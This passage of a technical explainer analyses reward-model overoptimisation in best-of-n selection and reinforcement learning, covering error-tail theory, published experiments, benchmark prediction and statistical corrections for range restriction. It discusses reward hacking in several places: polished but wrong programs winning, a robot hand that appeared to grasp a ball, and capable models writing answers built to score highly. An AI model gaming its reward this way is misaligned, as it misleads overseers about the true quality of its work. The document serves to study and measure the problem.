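which rises to 0.55 at n = 4, sinks to 0.45 at n = 26 and then climbs towards 1.

Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold, which is that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, V has at most one, and once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw will help. This can fail when a team averages over prompts, because an average of single-peaked curves can have several peaks, for instance if quality turns down early on easy prompts and late on hard ones.

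### Four kinds of error

Whether Q turns down depends on the distribution of the proxy's large errors. Gui and colleagues analyse a proxy that equals true quality plus an error, where quality is bounded above and below. A very high score can then come from a good output or a large error, and the balance depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

The simplest case is a task with right and wrong answers. Suppose half of all answers are right, a right answer scores 1 plus an error, and a wrong answer scores the error alone. To reach a score of s, a right answer needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong one needs an error of s. If p is the density of the errors, the odds that the answer is right are

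p(s − 1) / p(s)

For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, these odds are exp(s − ½), which grows without limit. The density of Laplace errors falls exponentially on both sides of zero, so the odds are the same at every score above 1, about 4 to 1 when the standard deviation is 1. Student's t distribution has heavier tails. With three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, its density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², and the odds fall back toward 1 to 1 as s grows, because an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99.

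In the last column of the table, the errors are normal again, but those on wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3.

| Score | Right, normal errors | Right, Laplace errors | Right, Student t errors | Right, normal errors that are wider for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% | 42% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% | under 0.1% |

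The proxies with normal, Laplace and Student t errors all have a correlation of 0.45 with correctness. At a score of 2, a team would probably prefer the one with Student t errors, but the three behave very differently under heavy selection.

With normal errors, every extra draw helps, and the average quality of winners approaches the best possible value, though it may do so slowly. In this example, best-of-100 still returns a wrong answer 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 3% of the time. A perfect checker would fail only if every draw were wrong.

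With Laplace errors, quality rises to a plateau, which matches El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result for exponentially distributed errors. By n = 8, about 95% of selected answers score above 1, where 80% of answers are right, so further draws improve quality very little.

If the reward model's errors follow a Student t or another heavy-tailed distribution, the winners' quality eventually falls back to the average of random outputs as n grows, because the winning scores become so extreme that they are evidence only of a huge error. When answers are either right or wrong and half are right, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 11 with three degrees of freedom and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed these values, so the best n depends on the shape of the tail, and the size of the errors mainly affects the peak quality.

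The winners' average quality can take a very long time to fall back to that of random outputs. If the proxy's errors follow a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the winners' advantage shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν). Halving it takes 8 times as many draws when ν is 3, but about a billion times as many when ν is 30. Errors with ν = 30 are therefore harmless at any n a team could realistically use, even though they are technically heavy-tailed.

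Gui and colleagues also find that when errors are independent and the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. For any other error density, there is a task with just two quality levels on which Q falls somewhere.

Independence is the assumption that the last column drops, and the result is worse than a return to the average. If errors are normal but their spread depends on quality, the winners' quality tends to whichever quality level has the widest errors. For an error with standard deviation σ, the log-density of a score s from an output of quality r is, apart from a small term,

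−(s − r)²/(2σ²)

At large s the s² term dominates, and it depends only on σ. Quality enters only through a term proportional to s, so once scores are high enough, a modest difference in spread outweighs any difference in average score. If the reward model is most erratic on the worst outputs, perhaps because its training data contained few like them, best-of-n will eventually return the worst outputs and do worse than a random pick.

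### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Some developers train a language model against the proxy instead of selecting with it. They usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model, hoping to keep the model to outputs on which the proxy is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail, meaning the chance of a very high score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A model can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

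Suppose, for instance, that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A model could produce outputs that score above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behave exactly like the base model. This would raise the average proxy reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. If it instead produced outputs scoring above a million one time in 100,000, the average would rise by the same amount with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. With normal scores, raising the average by 15 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

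Nearly all of this model's outputs are the base model's outputs, so average quality hardly changes unless the rare extreme ones are extraordinarily good. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such models exist, but note that training need not find one. By contrast, they also prove that loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit.

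Best-of-n cannot exploit freak scores in this way, because n fixes how far it moves from the base model, but it is still vulnerable to heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs scoring above a cut-off returns to that of random outputs as the cut-off rises. Unlike the analysis by Gui and colleagues, their proof doesn't require quality to have an upper limit.

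A proxy can fail in the upper tail even when its errors are light-tailed, if those errors depend on quality. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the proxy is exact for every output more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the other outputs, the proxy has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. This proxy has a correlation of about 0.52 with quality, and its errors average zero at every quality level. Yet among outputs scoring above 5, mediocre ones outnumber excellent ones by nearly 20,000 to one.

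The footnote gives 0 as the limit of average quality as selection becomes stricter. The limit should be 1, because extreme scores come mostly from the best of the mediocre outputs, which need slightly smaller errors to reach them. The conclusion still holds, since quality stops improving at one standard deviation above the mean, whereas in the normal model with the same correlation it would grow without limit. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled appeared to have light tails, so they suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

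### Right and wrong answers

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, take a different approach to errors of unequal width. When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds if the best-scoring right answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one. If a share p of answers is right, this compares the maximum of about np scores with the maximum of about n(1 − p) scores. For large n, the outcome depends only on the upper tails of the two groups' scores.

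The curve's initial and final directions depend on different conditions. Going from one draw to two raises accuracy if pairwise accuracy, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, is above one half. At large n, the direction depends on whether right or wrong answers have the heavier upper tail of scores. For normal scores, the group with the wider spread has the heavier tail, and the means matter only if the spreads are equal. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy therefore rises at first and eventually falls toward zero.

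To estimate when the wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues use the approximation that the largest of n normal draws lies √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Let right answers have mean μc and spread σc, and wrong answers μw and σw. The two maxima are equal when

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

In the last column of the earlier table, the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.3. The two maxima are equal when √(2 log n) = 1/0.3 = 3.33, so n* is about 260.

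The formula is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If wrong answers had a spread of 1.5, n* would be about 7. With a spread of 1.1, it would be 5 × 10²¹, too large for the eventual collapse to matter in practice. A team would need precise estimates of both spreads before relying on n*.

Nor is n* the best n. Yano and colleagues describe it as a rough scale for the crossover and not as the optimum, and the example shows how far apart these can be. With half of the answers right, the share of correct winners is:

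| n | 1 | 2 | 15 | 260 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct winners | 50% | 61% | 71% | 64% | 51% |

Accuracy peaks at around n = 15 because the calibration curve turns down within the top 5% of scores. By n = 260, accuracy has fallen seven percentage points, although selection is still much better than guessing. The true crossover, where right and wrong winners are equally common, comes only after n = 3,000. The formula puts it too early because √(2 log n) overstates the expected largest of n normal draws, as it did for n = 100. The expected maximum doesn't reach 3.33 standard deviations until there are about 1,400 answers of each kind.

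This reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time. If the scores of right and wrong answers both had a spread of 1 and their means were slightly closer together, that figure could still be 73%, but best-of-n accuracy would keep rising towards 100% as n grows.

### Defects too rare to notice

A fault at the very top of the score range has no effect until n is large enough for winners to come from there. Gui and colleagues make this precise. Take two calibration curves that agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of scores. The average quality of their winners can differ only when the winner falls in that fraction, so at any n the difference is at most

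(highest quality − lowest quality) · (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

The defect's effect is at most nδ times the range of quality. It is very small while n is well below 1/δ and reaches most of its full size once n is well above 1/δ.

Suppose a reward model has a blind spot that makes every answer in the top 0.1% of its scores wrong, while nine in ten answers just below that band are right. The following figures compare this model with one without the blind spot.

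| n | Winners from the top 0.1% | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.7 points |
| 64 | 6% | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 57 points |

A team that never goes beyond best-of-8 can ignore the blind spot, but one that tested at n = 64 might attribute a 6-point loss to chance, then raise n to 1,000 and lose more than half of its correct answers. The random sample is unlikely to reveal the problem, because only about 3 of 3,000 labelled outputs would fall in the affected band, too few to change the correlation much.

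The same reasoning applies to rare errors that are not confined to a band of scores. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed on one output in 1,000 and normal on the rest, its winners will eventually be no better than random outputs as n grows, because the heavy-tailed errors produce almost all of the most extreme scores. At n = 10, however, these errors can change average quality by at most 1% of its range.

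Results for best-of-n up to some value K, however accurate, therefore cannot rule out a fall in quality beyond K. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any such set of results, another calibration curve fits them as closely as one likes but gives winners that, for large enough n, are no better than random outputs.

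## Experiments on reward models under best-of-n selection

Experiments can show whether a real reward model's calibration curve turns downward. The main sign is that the winners' average quality falls as n grows, which restriction of range alone cannot cause.

### A gold score that rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues published the first careful measurements in 2022, using language models from the GPT-3 family. They scored 100,000 pairs of outputs with a gold model and labeled the higher-scoring output in each pair as better. They then trained proxies on 90% of these comparisons, ran best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the gold scores of the selected outputs.

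The winners' gold score rose at first and later fell, although their proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves follow

gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then tested it on a run that went up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the gold scores accurately.

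Under the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If a proxy's gold score peaks at 2 nats, for instance, the best n is about 19, and best-of-8,100 does no better than a random pick.

Restriction of range alone would leave β close to zero. In the normal model the gain is ρm, and m stays between 1.29d and 1.34d for every n from 4 to 1,000, so the gain is almost proportional to d. A weaker reward model has a smaller α, but its gain still rises with d.

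Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers. But the shape of the curve doesn't identify the cause, because independent errors with heavy tails could also explain the fall. Their proof that gold scores must keep rising covers only errors that are independent of quality and either normally distributed or very small.

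Better proxies delayed or reduced the decline in gold score, and β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons, since proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. The size of the language model generating the outputs mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

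### More comparisons, a higher peak

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked how the achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They model selection as picking from independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, and they derive two limits on the gain, both in standard deviations of true quality.

The KL divergence, K, sets one limit on the gain. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + t/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K). The limit applies even to a perfect selector. For best-of-100 selection, K is 3.6 nats, so the limit is 2.69, and a perfect selector gains 2.51.

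The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and their labels carry no information about any other response. If a share p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the selector can do no better than find the best of about 2pM normal draws. Together,

gain ≤ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

A simple scheme comes close to this limit. It takes √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals their order if the labels are accurate. Since log √M is half of log M, the scheme's gain for large budgets is lower than the limit by a factor of at most about √2.

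The maximum gain that the data allow rises very slowly as comparisons are added. If every compared response is relevant (p = 1), the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. To use the extra data, a team must also raise K roughly in proportion to log M, which for best-of-n means increasing n as some power of M.

Aouad and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter language model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They had a 70-billion-parameter gold model compare 300 pairs of responses per prompt, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n.

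For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is very strong evidence that the peak grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root, because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies trained on clean labels. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

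The square-root formula still explained about 95% or more of the variation in the noisy version, where 33.6% of the labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking. The pattern also held even though gold scores departed from the normal model on the four prompts that the researchers examined closely, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

These results can occur even if the proxy does not get worse at high scores. In the normal model with n up to 8,192, the gain is always largest at n = 8,192, where it is about 3.8ρ. If more training data raises ρ, this peak gain rises too, even though the calibration curve never turns down. The scaling law describes only the height of the peak, while Gao's formula also describes the fall after it.

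### What a gold model leaves untested

Gold scores can overstate the gain in human-rated quality. Suppose gold scores correlate at 0.8 with human ratings, and a proxy correlates at 0.7 with gold scores. If the errors of the proxy and the gold model are unrelated, the proxy's correlation with human ratings is 0.56 under the normal model. Choosing the best of 100 responses by proxy score then raises the gold score by 1.76 standard deviations but human-rated quality by only 1.41.

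Errors shared by the proxy and the gold model would be harder to detect. If both overrate confident answers, selection picks more of them and the gold score goes up. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human labels. They also point out that people can prefer an output that only looks right, and cite a robot hand that learned to appear to grasp a ball.

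Aouad and colleagues added random noise to the labels, which tests only one kind of labelling error. Random noise averages out over many comparisons, unlike a bias that most human labellers share.

### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming problems avoid the difficulty because a program can check each answer. Gui and colleagues had one language model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school-level ones. Four reward models scored every answer, giving eight curves, one for each reward model on each problem set. When the reward models saw the question and answer in the usual format, none of the curves showed a statistically clear fall by n = 256.

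One reward model, Tulu-3 8B, did fail when given only the answer, presented as if the user had written it. On the competition problems, the accuracy of the answers it selected peaked at n = 4, then dropped by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). It still ranked right answers above wrong ones 58% of the time, but the 1% of answers it scored highest were right 3.1 percentage points less often than average. Restriction of range can't make the top answers worse than average, so this is a clear case of a proxy that gets worse near the top.

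The change of format, and not only the missing question, probably contributed to the fall. When the researchers restored the usual format and wrote "[Question omitted]" where the question belonged, the top 1% was again better than average, by 4.9 points, and the fall was no longer statistically clear. Reward models can thus fail on inputs laid out differently from their training data, even if the answers are identical.

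The larger test used a public collection called PPE, which has 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts on each of five tasks. The tasks cover mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Thirteen reward models on five tasks make 65 pairs. For each pair, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average for all 32. The top four were worse than average in six pairs, all on the programming task:

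| Reward model | Right answer outscores wrong one | Top four minus average (points) | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

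The reward models in the bottom four rows ranked right programs below wrong ones more often than not, so even best-of-2 made results worse. This is a simpler explanation than a fault in the upper tail. In the normal model, if a proxy correlates negatively with quality, quality falls with each increase in n, even if the proxy's errors do not change at high scores.

Eurus-RM-7B did slightly better than chance on ordinary pairs, improved from n = 1 to n = 2, and then declined, which requires the curve of quality against reward to turn down. It was the only one of the 65 pairs with a statistically clear fall after an initial rise. Skywork-Llama-8B also rose and then fell, but its fall could be due to chance.

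The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-RM-7B's top four programs were 13.0 points better than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. On Claude 3 Haiku's programs, accuracy also fell by 17.8 points between its peak and n = 32. A team that tested the reward model on one language model's outputs could easily be wrong about how well it works on another's.

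Wrong programs that scored near the top looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include documentation, but less likely to contain examples or tests. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores. The 13 reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better on code.

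Ordinary accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as the accuracy of the top four responses did. Gui and colleagues split each pair's prompts into two halves, used one half to choose a limit on n, and checked on the other half whether the limit helped. It clearly helped in nine of 130 cases. They then ranked all the cases by predicted risk and calculated the AUC, the chance that a case where the limit helped ranks above a case where it didn't. The AUC was 0.983 for the accuracy of the top four responses and 0.972 for ordinary accuracy over all pairs.

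With only nine cases, this difference is well within the margin of error. On these data, the usual measure was nearly as good a warning as the specialised one, because the reward models that failed at the top were also poor everywhere else. But in a simulation where the proxy's errors were largest on bad outputs, the same researchers found a proxy that ordered 83% of pairs correctly, yet whose selected outputs got worse after n = 32. The spread of the top scores, which a team can measure without labels, predicted poorly on the real data, with an AUC of 0.355.

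### Ten thousand answers per problem

PPE has only 32 responses per prompt, so it cannot show how reward models perform at large n. Yano and colleagues used a dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems cover mathematics, formal proofs and programming. The researchers scored the responses with six recent reward models and simulated best-of-n by repeatedly drawing n responses.

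Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of the combinations. In 71%, right answers had the higher average but wrong answers had the wider spread. For normally distributed scores, this is the condition under which accuracy first rises and eventually collapses as n grows. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, whose scores for right answers had the wider spread on two of three datasets.

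If the collapse came early, accuracy over all problems should have fallen at large n. For the four reward models with full tables, it kept rising:

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Reward-hacking subset, n = 32 | Reward-hacking subset, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
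| Llama-3.1-8B (RewardBench 2) | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Increasing n 256-fold still produced small gains, so a wider spread of wrong scores, though common, did not prevent improvement.

Part of the reason may be that variance depends on both ends of a distribution, whereas best-of-n uses only the upper one. On school-level mathematics, most of the reward models gave scores with a long tail towards low values, so much of the extra spread among wrong answers may come from very bad answers that best-of-n would never select. The normal distribution also fitted some of the scores poorly. For one reward model on competition mathematics, the scores of wrong answers passed a test of normality only 9% of the time, while a skewed version of the normal distribution passed 41% of the time. Where the spreads differ only slightly, the collapse can also occur at n far above 8,192.

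The last two columns of the table cover problems on which Yano and colleagues found reward hacking. Accuracy on these problems fell steeply, which restriction of range cannot explain. The size of the fall needs careful interpretation, though. A draw of 8,192 different responses out of 10,000 contains the single highest-scoring one 82% of the time, so accuracy on any one problem at n = 8,192 depends on a handful of responses. Selecting problems where accuracy fell will therefore favour those whose top response happens to be wrong.

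An average over problems can hide such failures. If a reward model improves the answers to most problems and makes the answers to a few much worse, overall accuracy still rises, but a user with one of those few problems gets a worse answer from a larger n.

### Accuracy among strong answers

Restriction of range implies that a reward model will order strong answers less accurately than ordinary ones, simply because strong answers are closer together in quality. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy separately among strong and weak answers, before and after improving the scoring method.

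The researchers scored answers with rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer names the correct diagnosis. One language model wrote a rubric for each prompt, another checked each answer against it, and the score was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. To refine a rubric, the researchers showed the first model two answers and asked it to add criteria that tell them apart. They compared refinement on pairs of "good" answers with refinement on pairs of "great" ones from a stronger model.

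The next table shows how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1, which served as the gold standard, on 1,000 prompts.

| Rubric | Pairs of strong answers | Pairs of weak answers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four great and varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

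Most of the 26-point gap in the first row may have causes other than the rubric failing on strong answers. The researchers counted ties as errors. Strong answers meet most of the criteria on a short list, so they probably tie often, and an accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the rubric did worse than chance. The strong and weak answers also came from two different language models rather than from the top and bottom of one model's scores. Some loss of accuracy is normal when answers are similar in quality.

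Comparing rows within a column is more informative, because the answer pairs come from the same source. The range of quality therefore stays the same, and restriction of range cannot explain an improvement. Refining on four great pairs added 8.9 points among strong answers but only 2.7 among weak ones. Some of the improvement probably came from breaking ties, which would also help best-of-n selection. The difference between the last two rows is within sampling error.

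The refined rubrics also gave better results in reinforcement learning. On health questions, a model trained with the initial rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time, while one trained with rubrics refined on four pairs of great and varied responses beat it 34.4% of the time. With longer training, the first model peaked early and then declined quickly, while the second maintained its performance for much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the gains could partly reflect its own preferences. Scores also rose from 0.30 to 0.35 on a separate health benchmark with criteria from medical experts. Zhang and colleagues did not test best-of-n.

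### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

Their measure of success divides the gain from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model directly. For best-of-n, this ratio is the same as recovery. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with success under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes had quite different results.

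In the normal model, accuracy and recovery both depend only on ρ, so accuracy measured on the right outputs would predict recovery perfectly. The link can weaken without any fault in the upper tail, for example when benchmark prompts differ from the prompts on which a team will use the reward model. Under best-of-n, success on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts.

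The choice of answers in the benchmark also mattered. The most informative test pairs for best-of-n combined a middling answer with a poor one, while those for reinforcement learning combined a top answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning pushes outputs further up the quality scale, so accuracy among strong answers matters more. Their best-of-n result also fits the calculation that recovery depends on how well the proxy ranks ordinary outputs. Drawing the test answers from the language model being optimised did not reliably improve prediction.

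The proxies in this study differed only in how many training labels were wrong. Real reward models also differ in what they overrate, such as length or a confident tone, and a benchmark may miss these faults. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent tests would.

Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence that proxy reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons reach similar gold scores at n = 1,000, whether they are large models trained on little data or small models trained on a lot.

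Researchers later designed benchmarks to predict outcomes better. Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with results under best-of-n. They found that a high score was not enough for reinforcement learning, and that a reward model worked better if it came from the same base model as the model in training. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, recommend making many comparisons between good and bad answers to each prompt, using answers from a variety of models. They also warn against designing a benchmark solely to predict overoptimisation, because the designs that predicted it best were worse at predicting some measures of final performance.

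Benchmark accuracy is thus a reasonable way to shortlist reward models for best-of-n, particularly if the benchmark's prompts resemble those in use, but it is a weaker guide to how well they will work in reinforcement learning.

### How reinforcement learning differs

Best-of-n can only return one of the n outputs it samples from the base model. If the base model writes a certain output once in a billion samples, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a million prompts, however high its proxy reward. Reinforcement learning can make that output the usual answer, at a KL divergence of about 21 nats from the base model.

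Every best-of-n winner is an output of the base model, so a calibration curve fitted to enough base-model outputs covers the winners too. After reinforcement learning, the model may write kinds of answers that were not in the sample. Two answers with the same proxy reward can then have very different expected quality, depending on which model wrote them. Neither the restriction formula nor the calibration curve accounts for this, so a team would need new labels on the trained model's outputs.

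For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula:

gain in gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gain returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the value of d where it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. For best-of-n, it returns to zero at four times the KL divergence at the peak. But KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, since changes to a model that are unrelated to reward still count towards it.

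When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, so it isn't simply the riskier method. In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence and acted much like stopping early. The researchers suspected that other training settings might change this result.

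Aouad and colleagues also tested their scaling law on exponential tilting, an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and it fitted about equally well. But their version reweights 8,192 responses that the base model had already written, so the result is weak evidence about a trained model that finds new ways to score highly.

Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3. With best-of-n selection, a capable base model could also write answers designed to score highly on the reward model, and selection would then favour those answers.

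## Estimating a proxy's reliability on selected outputs

A team that labels some of its best-of-n winners will usually find a lower correlation between proxy reward and quality than it found on random outputs. The team can calculate how large a drop to expect from restriction of range and check whether the observed drop is larger.

### Correcting a correlation and predicting one

Hiring researchers often have performance data only on the people an employer accepted. They measure the correlation r in that group and estimate what it would have been among all applicants. If the employer selected on the test score itself, they use a formula called Thorndike's Case 2, which is the earlier restriction formula solved for ρ:

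ρ = r / √(r² + v(1 − r²))

As before, v is the variance of scores in the selected group divided by their variance in the whole group. *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) gives an example in which r is 0.30 and selection has halved the standard deviation of the scores. Then v is 0.25, and the estimated correlation for all applicants is 0.53.

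With best-of-n, a team can label random outputs as well as winners. It can then measure ρ on the random outputs, use the original restriction formula to predict the correlation among winners, and compare that prediction with the observed correlation. For ρ = 0.7 and n = 100, normally distributed scores give v = 0.18 and a predicted correlation of 0.39. The next table shows how much the observed correlation could differ from 0.39 by chance.

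| Labelled winners | Standard error | Range containing 95% of observed correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.21 to 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.33 to 0.44 |

An observed correlation of 0.35 is not a concern in any of these samples. A correlation of 0.05 among 1,000 winners is more than ten standard errors below what restriction of range predicts, so something else must be lowering it. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for a correlation of 0.05 among 100 winners, but it is a plausible one among 30.

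The prediction has its own sampling error. If the team estimated ρ from only 200 random outputs, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.04, and the resulting uncertainty in the prediction would exceed the sampling error from 1,000 winners. The team also needs labels for several random outputs on each prompt to standardise quality within each prompt.

Applying the formula in reverse to the winners' correlation gives a less precise estimate. With 100 labelled winners, the range from 0.21 to 0.54 becomes 0.44 to 0.83 after correction. *Indirect Selection*, a companion to the textbook chapter with the SAT example, approximates the corrected standard error by dividing the observed one by the ratio of the observed correlation to the corrected one. Here that gives about 0.15, which is too large because the approximation treats the ratio as fixed, when it rises with the observed correlation.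 Correcting the two ends of the range avoids this error.

### Testing the slope and spread directly

A low correlation among the winners doesn't show what went wrong. Regressing quality on the score and checking the slope and residual spread separately helps, because selection on the score should change neither.

The team can therefore fit a straight line to the random outputs and another to the winners, using the same units for both. In the normal model with ρ = 0.7, it should find the following among best-of-100 winners:

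| Measure | Expected value | Standard error, 100 winners | Standard error, 1,000 winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 1.76 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Slope | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Residual spread | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Correlation | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Comparing average quality is often the most sensitive of these tests. In the earlier example, the proxy's scores stop tracking quality above 1.5 standard deviations, so its best-of-100 winners have an average quality of 1.15 instead of 1.76. With 100 labels, that shortfall is about eight standard errors. The slope among the same winners falls from 0.70 to about zero, a drop of only about four standard errors.

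If the slope and average quality are as expected but the residual spread among winners is twice as large as expected, the winners' correlation falls to 0.21, but users still get the full average gain from selection. The score is then less useful for deciding which winners to send to human reviewers, but reducing n would not help. If the slope had fallen to zero instead, further draws would waste money.

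### When the correction gives the wrong answer

Both failures also mislead a team that works backwards, estimating the correlation on random outputs from the correlation among winners. When the proxy levels off, the winners' correlation and the corrected value are both near zero, though the correlation on random outputs is 0.7. With the doubled spread, the correction turns 0.21 into about 0.44. Carretta and Ree list non-linear relationships among the situations in which none of the standard corrections is appropriate.

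Case 2 also fails when one reward model selected the outputs and the team wants to evaluate another. This happens easily, because a company with a deployed system will have many labelled winners and may test a new reward model on them. Suppose the old and new models each have a correlation of 0.7 with quality on random outputs, with independent errors. Among best-of-100 winners chosen by the old model, the old model's correlation is 0.39 and the new model's is 0.60. The team would conclude that the new model is much better, although the two are equally good.

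Applying Case 2 to the new model's scores doesn't fully solve the problem. Selection by the old model reduced their standard deviation by only 10%, and the corrected correlation is 0.65. The right formula is Thorndike's Case 3. Let Z be the score that selected the outputs, X the score under test and R quality, and let w = 1/v − 1, where v refers to Z. Then

ρ(X,R) = (r(X,R) + r(X,Z)·r(R,Z)·w) / √((1 + r(X,Z)²·w)(1 + r(R,Z)²·w))

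where the team measures every r among the winners. In the example this gives 0.70. Brown and colleagues warn against using the correlation between X and Z from the unselected group, which would make the result too high.

Le and Schmidt (2006) explain that hiring researchers can rarely use Case 3, because employers choose people partly on recommendation letters and impressions that nobody turned into numbers. Case 3 is easier to use in best-of-n, because the system computes Z for every output and can store it. Case 3 is also needed when an LLM judge's grades vary between runs and the team regrades the winners and tests the new grades, because these are different scores from the ones used to select the winners.

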